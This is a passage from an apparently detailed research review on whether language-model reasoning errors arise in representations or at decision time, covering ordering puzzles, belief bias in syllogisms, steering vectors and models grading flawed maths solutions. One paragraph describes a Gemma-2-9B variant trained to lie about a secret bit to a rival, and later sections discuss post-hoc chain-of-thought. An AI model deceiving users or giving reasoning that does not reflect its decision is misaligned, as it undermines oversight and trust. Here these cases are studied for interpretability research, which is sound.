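The maze task, with its questions about moves on a grid, avoids this problem. Each false endpoint is the true endpoint of another path, so an answer such as (1, −1) gives no clue without the moves, and a probe without them scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. For paths of two or three moves, its margin AUC was 0.587, less than half as far above chance as the probe's 0.704. This goes against the paper's main claim that most apparently hidden knowledge is already in the logits, at least for a small model that can only partly do the task. For longer paths, where the probe found little, the margin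 AUC fell to 0.538, and the researchers concluded that the model lacked the knowledge.

A somewhat larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, shows a misplaced threshold most clearly. It answered 52.5% of the maze questions correctly, but its margin AUC was 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised accuracy to 70.9%, a gain that plausibility can't explain.

### Ordering puzzles: a default and a signal

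Jiang and Zhai drew a similar distinction from behavioural tests, using their yes/no questions about the two ends of a line. The puzzles describe lines of 4 to 1,024 people by comparing neighbours. Each puzzle also has a reworded version with the same meaning, so "Amy is in front of Bob" might become "Bob is behind Amy". A model that has mastered the rule should answer both versions correctly. On lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original puzzles correctly, but answered both versions correctly for only 56.8%.

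The puzzles are easier than they look, because the person at the front never appears behind anyone. One comparison that mentions either end is enough to answer the question, so the model can answer correctly without reconstructing the line. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this and so treat failures as more informative than successes.

For Qwen3.5-9B, whose weights are public, they split the answer margin into two parts, measured in logits. The *default* is how far the margins lean towards yes regardless of the right answer, and the *signal* is how much they change with the right answer. The table covers lines of up to 32 people, before and after reinforcement learning on other ordering relations.

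| Model and wording | Accuracy | Answered yes | Default | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, front/behind | 55.5% | 96% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Original, left/right | 69.5% | 82% | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| Trained, front/behind | 87.5% | 64% | 1.37 | 3.60 |
| Trained, left/right | 97.5% | 55% | −0.22 | 7.64 |

In the original model, the default is nearly the same for both wordings, but the signal is more than twice as strong for left and right. The difference in accuracy between the wordings therefore comes mostly from the signal, although the model answers yes too often with both. Training on other relations had a different effect from the worked examples given to Qwen3-0.6B. It made the signal almost six times as strong on the front and behind puzzles, which were not in the training, and left most of the default in place. A bias towards yes can evidently shrink because the threshold moves or because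 the signal grows, and the rate of yes answers alone does not show which happened.

A linear probe on the original model identified the right answer on the front and behind puzzles perfectly (AUC 1.00), while the model answered yes to 96% of them. Jiang and Zhai consider this consistent with a default that overwhelms usable information, but they do not rule out earlier errors in how the model represents the puzzle. Whether a new threshold would have been enough depends on how widely the margins vary around their averages, as well as on the default and the signal, which is why Villuri and colleagues measured offsets in standard deviations.

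The probe did worse on longer lines. On the second version of the puzzles, its AUC at layer 26 was 0.98 for 16 people, 0.75 for 64 and 0.54 for 256. These are rough estimates, with only 30 pairs of puzzles at each length, but the decline is steep. Errors on short lines look like decision-time failures, but on long lines a linear probe at that layer and position finds almost no information that the decision could use.

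An intervention on another model, Qwen3-8B, shows that consistent answers can be a bad sign. Jiang and Zhai disabled four attention heads, which removed about 40% of the signal, while disabling random heads removed at most 3%. The model then gave matching answers to the two versions of a puzzle 93% of the time instead of 81%, but its accuracy on the original versions fell from 64.5% to 59.0%. With less signal, the model gave its default answer more often, and that answer was the same for both versions.

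Written reasoning removed nearly all of GPT-5.4's errors within the main range of lengths. Low effort, at about 1,000 reasoning tokens, already raised its accuracy from 77.1% to 97.7%. Without access to the model's logits, one can't tell how much of its original error came from a default and how much from a weak signal. In a separate test on puzzles involving 2,048 people, high effort gave 94.0% accuracy on the original puzzles but 65.0% on the equivalent ones, even though the model used more than 16,000 reasoning tokens on average for the equivalent puzzles.

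## Syllogisms: when validity and plausibility share a direction inside the model

Validity and plausibility were hard to separate in Villuri and colleagues' test, but syllogisms let researchers vary the two independently. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion that together relate three categories, and changing the categories leaves the logic untouched. This one is valid, with an absurd conclusion:

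> All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore some dogs are cats.

This one is invalid, with a true conclusion:

> No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. Therefore some dogs are canines.

If the premises of the first argument were true and any canines existed, those canines would be both dogs and cats. Every sentence in the second argument is true, but two groups that both exclude cats need not overlap. *Belief bias* is the tendency to accept arguments like the second and reject arguments like the first. Researchers who study language models usually call it a *content effect*.

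Psychologists first described this bias in people. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave new syllogisms to people and to models of that period, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both were more accurate when the believability of the conclusion agreed with the logic. Most of the effect came from accepting believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Syllogisms that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models. On the much easier task of completing statements such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", content made little difference to accuracy.

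The bias persists, but its size now varies greatly between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested models on 160 syllogisms and found a bias of less than 2 percentage points in the best models and up to 46.9 points in weaker ones.

### The content effect in ten models

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for the source of the bias in the hidden states of ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. They built 1,280 syllogisms by combining all 64 possible pairs of premise types with ten sets of categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the conclusions are true in the real world ("plausible") and half are false. Qwen2.5-32B classified the 30% of syllogisms they kept for testing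 as follows.

| Argument | Conclusion | Correct, direct answer | Correct, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5% | 86.7% |

Their measure of the content effect compares accuracy when plausibility supports the right answer with accuracy when it opposes it. Writing *A* for accuracy,

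content effect = ½ [*A*(valid, plausible) − *A*(valid, implausible) + *A*(invalid, implausible) − *A*(invalid, plausible)]

For the direct answers, the score is ½ [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)], or 0.348. A score of 1 means plausibility decides every answer, and 0 means it makes no difference on average. With written reasoning, the score falls to 0.095 (0.096 in the paper's main table).

The percentages imply 384 test items and 75 wrong direct answers, 73 of which matched the plausibility of the conclusion. Validity still influenced the answers more than plausibility did. The model answered "valid" 63 percentage points more often for valid arguments than for invalid ones when plausibility was equal, and 35 points more often for plausible conclusions than for implausible ones when validity was equal.

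Every model showed some effect when it answered directly, with scores from 0.063 for Qwen3-32B to 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted only 29% of the valid arguments with false conclusions. When the models reasoned in writing first, the scores ranged from −0.006 to 0.147. The smallest scores mean little, because each of the four groups has only 75 to 120 test items and the margin of error for Qwen3-32B is about 0.06. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) raises the same concern about a recent competition that tested this bias with 960 syllogisms.

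Some of the labels also depend on the assumption that every category has at least one member. Bertolazzi and colleagues make this assumption, which the argument about dogs and cats requires, but their prompts do not mention it. Modern logic does not make it, and without it five of the 27 premise pairs that have a valid conclusion would have none. The assumption cannot explain the content effect by itself, because it applies equally to plausible and implausible conclusions. But plausibility may have more influence on an argument whose validity is open to dispute.

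### Two vectors and the angle between them

To find how a model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded its hidden state at the last position before the answer. They averaged the states that preceded the answer "valid", averaged those that preceded "invalid", and subtracted:

*v* = mean(*h* before "valid") − mean(*h* before "invalid")

This is a *difference-in-means vector*. Features that occur equally often in both groups cancel out, so the vector points along whatever distinguishes the groups on average. Unlike a probe, it has no weights to fit. They built a plausibility vector in the same way from 1,056 single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", which the model classified as true or false. For both vectors, they grouped the states by the model's answer, whether or not it was correct, to capture what the model treats as valid or true.

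They then added the validity vector when a model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". This reversed nearly every answer in late layers and almost none in early layers. The plausibility vector had the same effect on judgements of truth.

They next compared the two vectors in the layers where both reversed more than 75% of answers. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors was 0.48 to 0.64. For comparison, they built vectors from two unrelated judgements, whether a request is harmless or harmful and whether one category is broader or narrower than another. The validity vector's similarity was 0.10 to 0.13 with one of these vectors and −0.12 to −0.17 with the other.

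The plausibility vector also reversed judgements of validity, and the validity vector reversed judgements of truth. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where swapping the vectors reversed more than 75% of answers, and in Qwen3-4B it reversed about half.

A regression tested whether models with more similar vectors have a larger content effect. It used 57 combinations of model and prompt, from ten models with up to three wordings each of a direct prompt and a reasoning prompt. The coefficient for similarity was 0.557 (*p* = 0.017), so a rise in cosine from 0.48 to 0.64 goes with a rise of about 0.09 in the content effect. The size of this relation is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from 0.10 to 1.01. Asking for a direct answer instead of written reasoning added 0.188 to the content effect, about twice as much as that rise in similarity.

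This is the strongest case so far for errors arising in the representations. Unlike Ma and Miyao, Bertolazzi and colleagues measured similarity and errors in the same models and showed that their vectors change the models' answers. If a model represents "follows from the premises" and "is true" along much the same direction, later layers that use this direction will fail to distinguish the two.

However, a cosine of 0.48 to 0.64 corresponds to an angle of 50 to 61 degrees. Most of each vector's length is perpendicular to the other, so a later layer or a probe could still tell validity from plausibility. The overlap could explain how plausibility affects judgements of validity, but it does not show a representational failure in the strict sense, which would require that the hidden states do not separate valid from invalid arguments.

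### Validity, or the answer "yes"

The vectors are computed from states at the last position before the answer, grouped by that answer. They may therefore capture the verdict the model is about to give rather than the property it is judging. "Valid" and "true" are both affirmative verdicts, so a model with one general direction for affirming things would produce two similar vectors. Applying either one would reverse both kinds of judgement, even if the model had computed validity and plausibility separately in earlier layers.

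The two control tasks rule out some versions of this explanation. The task about broader and narrower categories uses the same ten sets of words and a similar prompt, in which the model should give the first answer if a condition holds and the second otherwise. Its vector has little in common with the validity vector, so the similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors does not come from shared vocabulary, from choosing between two labels or from choosing the first one.

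But neither control tests affirmation. "Hypernym" (the broader category) is no more affirmative than "hyponym" (the narrower one). In the other task, "harmful" is the affirmative answer but "harmless" is the favourable one, so the effects of affirmation and approval may cancel out. A better control would ask a yes/no question unrelated to truth or logic, such as whether the conclusion mentions dogs. If the vector from those answers also resembled the validity vector and reversed judgements of validity, affirmation would be the better explanation. One could also ask whether the argument is *invalid*, so that the correct answer for a valid argument is "no".

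The answer words may also make the steering vectors for validity and plausibility similar. In late layers, a vector that reverses the answer has to raise the logit of "valid" relative to "invalid", or of "true" relative to "false". If the readout matrix has similar vectors for "valid" and "true", and for "invalid" and "false", the steering vectors will be similar for that reason alone. Researchers could check this directly from the model's weights.

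There is independent evidence that models have a general direction for yes and no. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how one answer affects the next in 22 models, including Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. Each conversation contained a question such as "Is chess a sport?", a fixed answer of Yes or No, and then a different question about chess. The fixed answer shifted the model's response to the second question. Armstrong subtracted the hidden state at "No" from the state at "Yes" and averaged the difference over many questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups. Removing the resulting direction left at most 17% of the first answer's influence in any model. The direction is measured after the answer appears, so it partly reflects the word itself. No one has compared it with the validity vector, but the result makes a shared affirmative direction a realistic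 possibility in the two main models of the syllogism study. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue more broadly that many supposed concept directions follow the probabilities a model gives to its own answers.

The exchange of vectors needs a similar control. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies a different question, describes a suitable one. The researchers added their vectors while the model answered unrelated yes/no questions to which it normally said no, and it did not say yes more often. Bertolazzi and colleagues report no such test for the plausibility vector.

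Grouping states by the model's own answers causes a separate problem for the regression. In the test set, 67% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. Subtracting the averages therefore leaves some of any plausibility signal in the validity vector, and the more biased the model is, the more remains. Biased answers could thus make the vectors similar and produce a relation between similarity and bias, even if similar vectors do not cause bias. Giving plausible and implausible conclusions equal weight within each average would remove the problem.

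### The similarity remains when the bias goes

Written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect across the ten models (*p* < 0.01), but it did not significantly change the similarity between the vectors (*p* = 0.625). Ten models are too few to show that the similarity stayed exactly the same. Still, in Qwen3-14B the content effect nearly vanished while the two vectors remained well aligned.

This also limits the problem with the grouping, because if a model's answers barely depend on plausibility, there is little bias to affect its validity vector. Most of the similarity must have another source, and a shared affirmative direction would explain it well. A model that reasons in writing before giving its verdict still has to answer "valid" or "true", so the vectors should stay similar even when the reasoning was sound.

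A weaker form of the representational account could still hold, in which the overlap between plausibility and validity causes errors only when the signal about validity is weak. Suppose plausibility shifts the hidden state a fixed distance towards "valid", and the logic of the argument shifts it towards the correct verdict. If written reasoning strengthens the second shift, plausibility will change fewer answers, even though the angle between the vectors is the same. In plots of Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states, valid and invalid verdicts were indeed further apart after reasoning, with fewer cases near the boundary. Jiang and Zhai found the same pattern in their ordering puzzles, where training strengthened the signal and left most of the default in place.

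Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why reasoning helps, and suggest studying how the representations develop while a model writes. They conjecture that the overlap arises because most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, so a model seldom sees validity without truth during training. They did not test this on training data.

### Steering against the bias

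Their last experiment tried to correct the bias. They averaged the hidden states over all the validity prompts, did the same for all the plausibility prompts, and took the difference:

*d* = mean(*h* in the validity task) − mean(*h* in the plausibility task)

Bertolazzi and colleagues added 1.5 times this vector at one layer while a model judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, at layer 43 of 64, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043. The paper reports 96.70% accuracy for Qwen3-14B after steering, but one of its tables gives the model the same score for written reasoning, so the figure may be a copying error and is not safe to use. The researchers chose the layer in each model by how well the intervention worked, so these results are best cases.

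Although the vector added the same amount to every hidden state, it did not just push all the answers towards one verdict. A model that gave the same answer to everything would have a content effect of zero, but its accuracy would be 50%, because this measure weights the four groups equally. Accuracy stayed at 82%, so the vector must have changed how the later layers of Qwen2.5-32B respond to content.

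The small gain in accuracy is puzzling, though. Before steering, Qwen2.5-32B answered "valid" to 61% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions and 2% of the invalid ones. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, this puts the two groups 2.3 standard deviations apart, and they were probably at least as far apart among plausible conclusions. The direct answers were therefore already quite sensitive to logic, but the threshold for answering "valid" depended on plausibility. Setting the best threshold for each type of conclusion, and changing nothing else, should have raised accuracy to roughly 90%. Steering removed most of the errors in which the answer followed plausibility, but it must have introduced nearly as many other errors.

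Bertolazzi and colleagues see the reduced bias as further evidence that overlapping representations cause the bias. But the vector *d* comes from the difference between two tasks, so it contains everything that distinguishes their prompts, including the presence of premises and the instruction to judge logic. Adding *d* may work like a more emphatic instruction. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more specific target, training small networks to convert the hidden state for a sentence such as "All flowers need water" into the state for "All X need Y", which has the same form but no content to believe or doubt.

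Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried to reduce the bias without a theory of its cause. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms and tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They subtracted a model's average state before a wrong answer from its average state before a correct one, then added the resulting vector to the model's state in varying amounts. The best amount raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6%, but no fixed amount helped in two other models.

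Adding the steering vector generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, and subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. The vector seems mainly to have moved the answers towards "invalid" or "valid", since a vector for correct reasoning should improve accuracy on both kinds of argument. Applying a fixed amount of it therefore works much like moving a threshold. Steering also affected accuracy on ProntoQA, another test of deduction, raising it by 4 points for Llama-3.2-1B and lowering it by 10 for Gemma-2-9B.

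Valentino and colleagues then used the hidden state to choose which way to steer. Their method, K-CAST, takes the hidden state for a new argument and finds the most similar stored states from arguments whose validity is known. If most of those arguments are valid, it steers towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". A fixed amount of steering had not helped two of the models. With K-CAST, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6% in one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, and stayed at 85.3% in the other, Qwen2.5-3B.

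The result for Llama is evidence against a representational failure. The stored examples could guide the steering so well only if the model's hidden states already separated most valid arguments from invalid ones, including many that the model misjudged. Earlier work on attention heads supports the same conclusion. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites evidence that models have a circuit for syllogisms and that belief biases enter it from additional heads. If so, models process logic and belief at least partly in separate components before combining them.

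However, validity depends only on a syllogism's form, and the stored examples and test arguments came from the same set of forms. K-CAST could therefore succeed by matching a new argument to stored examples of the same form and copying their label. In that case, the hidden states would contain the argument's form, which the model needs in order to judge validity, but not necessarily a verdict. Storing examples of some forms and testing on others would show whether the hidden states also contain a verdict. The most informative items would be those where plausibility and validity conflict and the model's answer follows plausibility. If a probe trained on other forms could still identify the valid arguments among these items before the model answers, the errors would be decision-time failures.

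## Grading flawed solutions with correct answers: representations that change during reasoning

A believable conclusion can lead a model to accept an invalid syllogism, and a correct final answer can do the same for a badly argued piece of mathematics. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, first released in June 2026 and since revised, took mathematics problems with sound solutions and planted a flaw in the reasoning while keeping the right answer. (This is not the team that probed Gemma 2 for arithmetic errors.)

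In one problem, Jake watches a 52-hour show for half a day on Monday, 4 hours on Tuesday and a quarter of a day on Wednesday. On Thursday he watches for half as long as on the first three days combined, and the question is how many hours remain for Friday. The flawed solution begins with 22 + 11 = 33 and 52 − 33 = 19, and only later derives 22 and 11. Every line is true and 19 is correct, but the steps are in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 recalculated every value, found that they matched, described the order as "not ideal" and gave full marks.

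The dataset has 1,001 flawed solutions of four kinds. Some have shuffled steps, like Jake's, some leave out a necessary step, some rely on a premise that the researchers deleted from the question, and some argue in a circle.

### Models and people as graders

Nine reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, graded each solution from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the problems itself, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of those with wrong answers. When flawed solutions ended in the right answer, the share they caught ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, with GPT-5 at 51.6%.

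Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 adults in the United States, who solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flaws. The gap between solving and grading was about 6 points for people and much larger for most models. But the participants only saw problems from the easier of the two main sources, and they were stricter, marking down 16.9% of the sound solutions. Combining both rates gives a *d′* of about 1.6 for how well people separated flawed from sound solutions. GPT-5 marked down between 3.4% and 9.5% of the sound solutions, which puts its *d′* between 1.4 and 1.9. By this measure, it was about as sensitive to the flaws as people were, but it was less ready to deduct marks. Claude Fable 5 was more sensitive than people, and o1 was less sensitive.

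Some of the labels are also open to dispute. In one solution with a missing step, Henry has 40 miles of a bike trip left after his first stop, and his second stop is 15 miles before the end. The solution gives the correct distance between stops, 25 miles, without writing out 40 − 15. Many teachers would accept this solution, and people did little better than chance on missing steps. The instructions to the nine models warned against logical leaps and included an example of shuffled steps, but no example of a missing step.

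Sun and colleagues attribute the grading models' errors to *answer confirmation bias*, in which a grader works out the right answer, finds it in the solution, and then overlooks or excuses flaws in the steps. The researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the graders' written reasoning. Graders often solved the problem first, and when the solution's answer was right, they often missed a flaw or explained it away. They rarely explained flaws away when the answer was wrong.

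Haiku's labels are rough. It agreed with human annotators in 73 of 100 cases on whether a grader solved the problem first or traced the steps, where chance agreement would be about 51. Some of its judgements are also debatable. For example, one circular solution invoked a "Law of Categorical Consistency" to conclude that 20 of 60 vehicles were trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks because it contained the relation *t* + 2*t* = 60. Haiku's objection was that the student never wrote that equation, but the student did write that 20, "when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60", which is the same relation in words.

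Model judges seem similarly lenient with human solutions. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model judges with expert graders and found that the models were lenient when a solution looked plausible or reached the correct answer. In two cases, the judge identified the student's key error and still gave too high a score, so detecting an error does not guarantee a lower grade.

### A probe at the end of the solution

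Sun and colleagues asked four open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3, to grade solutions as correct or incorrect. They recorded each model's hidden state at the last token of the student's solution, before the model had written anything. They sorted the solutions into three groups: sound solutions that the model accepted, flawed solutions that it caught, and flawed solutions that it missed.

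For GPT-oss-20B, a linear probe trained on the accepted sound solutions and the caught flaws classified new examples of both with about 89% accuracy at layer 18. Its accuracy fell below 50% on the missed flaws. A second probe, trained on all three groups, stayed near 50% on the missed flaws. Sun and colleagues conclude that a correct answer corrupts the model's representation of invalid reasoning, and that no linear classifier can separate missed flaws from valid reasoning.

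The first probe cannot support that conclusion, because it may have learned to predict the model's verdict rather than whether the solution was valid. These two labels coincided in its training data, a problem that also arose in the study of reasoning types. A probe that predicted the verdict would classify every solution with a missed flaw as valid, because the model had accepted all of them.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, created an extreme case of this problem by training a version of Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With the ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. Jayabahu fitted a probe to the conversations with the ally and tested it on those with the rival. Its AUC for the true bit at the last layer was 0.006, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation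 scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, though it had about twice as many training examples. The bit also appeared outright in the prompt, which made the task much easier than judging a solution. Still, the result shows that a probe can score far below chance even when the truth is fully readable from the hidden states.

### How far the all-groups probe helps

Training the second probe on all three groups removes this ambiguity, because the missed flaws are cases where the solution is flawed but the model judged it correct. If the information were easy to read, this probe should have found it. Its failure is therefore better evidence of a representational failure than any result from the first probe.

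But the probe's accuracy on the missed flaws should be compared with how often it calls sound solutions invalid, not with 50%. The correct label for every missed flaw is "invalid", so accuracy on them is just the share that the probe calls invalid. If it flags 50% of the missed flaws and 10% of the sound solutions, for example, the bell-curve model gives an AUC of about 0.82, so the two groups are far from inseparable.

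The result also varies between models. The all-groups probes show different patterns in the three Qwen models, although they generally do worse on flaws the models missed than on flaws they caught. When Sun and colleagues break the results down by type of flaw, the probe often detects flaws that the models accept. Each cell in the table gives the share of flaws that the model's verdict detected, followed by the share that the all-groups probe detected.

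| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 94% / 97% | 88% / 96% | 100% / 98% |
| Missing premise | 68% / 66% | 63% / 68% | 73% / 78% |
| Shuffled steps | 23% / 84% | 17% / 84% | 50% / 93% |
| Missing step | 41% / 57% | 14% / 66% | 38% / 70% |

GPT-oss-20B accepted 77% of the shuffled solutions, and the probe missed only 16%. If both figures cover the same solutions, the probe caught at least 79% of those the model accepted. For the two Qwen models, the minimum is 81% and 85%. An average near 50% over all missed flaws can therefore combine good detection of one kind of flaw with poor detection of others. In discussing these figures, Sun and colleagues describe failure "at the behavioral level despite internal detection", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missed flaws are inseparable.

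A shuffled solution is also easy to recognise without judging its logic, for instance because it uses a number before deriving it or starts with what looks like a last step. The prompt for these four models listed gaps, invalid steps and invented premises as faults, but did not mention order, so the models may have detected the disorder without counting it as a fault. The probe's training labels marked shuffled solutions as invalid, but the models had no such labels. Sun and colleagues checked their probes against random labels, which would not expose this kind of cue. A classifier given only the text would help test whether the probe relies on it.

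The evidence for a representational failure is clearest for missing premises, where the probe does hardly better than the verdicts. But a probe on a single token may be too weak to detect what the model represents. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models from points within their written reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance, while probes that combined hidden states from many positions succeeded.

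In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic. Linear probes detected the error with an AUC above 0.98 in every model they tested, but the same probes were near chance at predicting whether it would make the final answer wrong. If a probe responds strongly to every planted error, its output will vary little between harmful and harmless ones.

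### Probing at successive points in the reasoning

Sun and colleagues also probed at ten points in the grader's written reasoning, from 10% of its length to the end. They again trained the probe only on sound solutions the grader accepted and flawed solutions it caught, then tracked the probe's estimate that a solution was valid. In GPT-oss-20B, the estimate stayed near 1 for the sound solutions and near 0 for the flawed solutions the grader caught. For the flawed solutions it missed, the estimate began at about 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. They interpret this as the correct answer gradually overriding the representation of the flaw.

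The same objection applies with more force here, because the probe was trained only on cases where truth and verdict agree. A probe that reads the approaching verdict should produce this curve, because the researchers selected the missed flaws for the model's eventual acceptance of them, and so any signal of the verdict has to end near that of the sound solutions. The 0.5 at the start would then mean that the model had not yet settled on a verdict. The researchers instead take it to mean that the states still carried some sign of the flaw, since the sound solutions scored near 1. Training the ten-point probes on all three groups would help decide between these readings, as would testing them on a fourth group, sound solutions that the model wrongly rejects. By the end, a probe that tracks the verdict should classify those solutions as invalid, whereas one that tracks validity should still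 classify them as valid.

A probe late in the reasoning may even be detecting the next few words the model will write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. In the puzzles the model went on to solve, they probed its hidden state just before it first named a wrong candidate. The probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. A separate probe identified the final answer 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. For Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the final answer was instead much easier to decode than the next option the model would name. The model, task and type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. A grader's hidden state just before it writes "this step is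 correct" may likewise reflect that sentence rather than a settled judgement.

The smooth average may also hide abrupt changes. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that models from three families typically commit to a final answer after a single pivotal step. If graders behave the same way, their assessment of each solution whose flaw they miss could flip abruptly from "invalid" to "valid", and the average would still rise gradually because the flips happen at different times.

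### Changing the answer

To test whether the answer itself affects the verdict, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added one to the final answer, so that Jake's 19 hours would become 20. They recorded the hidden states at the changed answer and patched them into the model's run on the original solution. The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped from correct to incorrect.

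| Model | Answer changed in the text | States patched at all layers | States patched at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer clearly matters. Both versions had the same reasoning, so this comparison is cleaner than comparing separate sets of solutions with right and wrong answers. But patching every layer is nearly the same as editing the text, which explains why the first two columns are so close.

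But a solution that ends in 20 hours is wrong, and a grader should reject it even if it doesn't detect the shuffled steps. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-oss-20B first accepted a vacuous derivation of an algebraic expression. After patching, it rejected the derivation because the student had written 22*a*⁵ instead of 21*a*⁵. The annotation scheme counts this as a strict rejection, although the model never mentioned the planted flaw, which was the vacuous reasoning.

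The flip rates did not differ significantly between types of flaw in any model tested, which is also what one would expect if the models simply rejected wrong answers. If a correct answer had been suppressing the detection of flaws, removing it should have helped most with shuffled steps, which the probes could already detect, and least with missing premises.

The experiment therefore shows that models use the answer as evidence when they grade, but it doesn't show that a correct answer keeps them from noticing the flaw. A better control would remove the final answer instead of falsifying it. If a model then noticed shuffled steps that it had missed before, the correct answer must have been preventing it from noticing them.

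### Whether the verdict comes before the reasoning

Another possibility is that a grader's verdict is fixed before it writes anything, and the reasoning only justifies it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tested for this in five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models without special training in reasoning (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ICML workshop, 2026). Their probe was a difference-in-means vector for the final answer, computed at the last token before the written reasoning.

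The probe predicted the final answer with an AUC of at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports statements, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped some models most on deduction, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The high AUCs cannot come from the probe detecting the correct answer instead of the model's own, because Gemma 2 2B got only 77% of the anachronism questions right and the probe still predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.997.

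Cox and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the models wrote. This flipped more answers than adding random directions of the same size. An earlier version of the paper, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, reported flips in over 50% of cases. The comparison with random directions is more informative, because a model reduced to guessing would also flip half its answers. Some steered models invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true premises but drew the opposite conclusion. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected that same statement.

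The researchers steered every token after the prompt, including the answer, so the vector may partly have influenced the choice of answer directly. They acknowledge this and suggest turning off the steering before the answer begins.

GPT-oss-20B, one of the models in the grading study, was also tested. Its answers were much less readable before reasoning began, except on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect compared with random directions. This fits the grading curve that starts near 0.5 and suggests that the model's verdicts on missed flaws usually form during reasoning.

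How early a probe can predict the final answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B. On MMLU, probes could predict the final answer from early in the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the answer became readable only gradually. A grading model might therefore represent early on that Jake has 19 hours left, but not yet have a verdict on the order of the steps.

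### Which hidden state decides the diagnosis

In *Reasoning as State Transition* (February 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how far hidden states change while a model reasons. They trained probes, mainly on versions of Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the correct answers to logic puzzles, chains of syllogisms and mathematics problems, then tested whether the probability a probe gave to the correct answer predicted the model's own success.

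Before the reasoning, AUCs were close to chance, at 0.51 to 0.59 on the hardest puzzles and the mathematics problems. Afterwards they were 0.62 to 0.90. The probabilities before and after were only weakly correlated, at 0.30 or less. So in these models, probing at the end of the question reveals little about the model's states when it answers.

The content of the written text caused most of the change. The probe's accuracy did not improve when the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, repetitions of the problem or reasoning about an unrelated problem. When they gave one model another model's reasoning, the probe's accuracy on the recipient followed the source model's pattern more closely than the recipient's usual one. On easy chains of syllogisms, however, where the probe was almost perfect at the start, its accuracy tended to fall as the model wrote, most of all in strong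 reasoning models.

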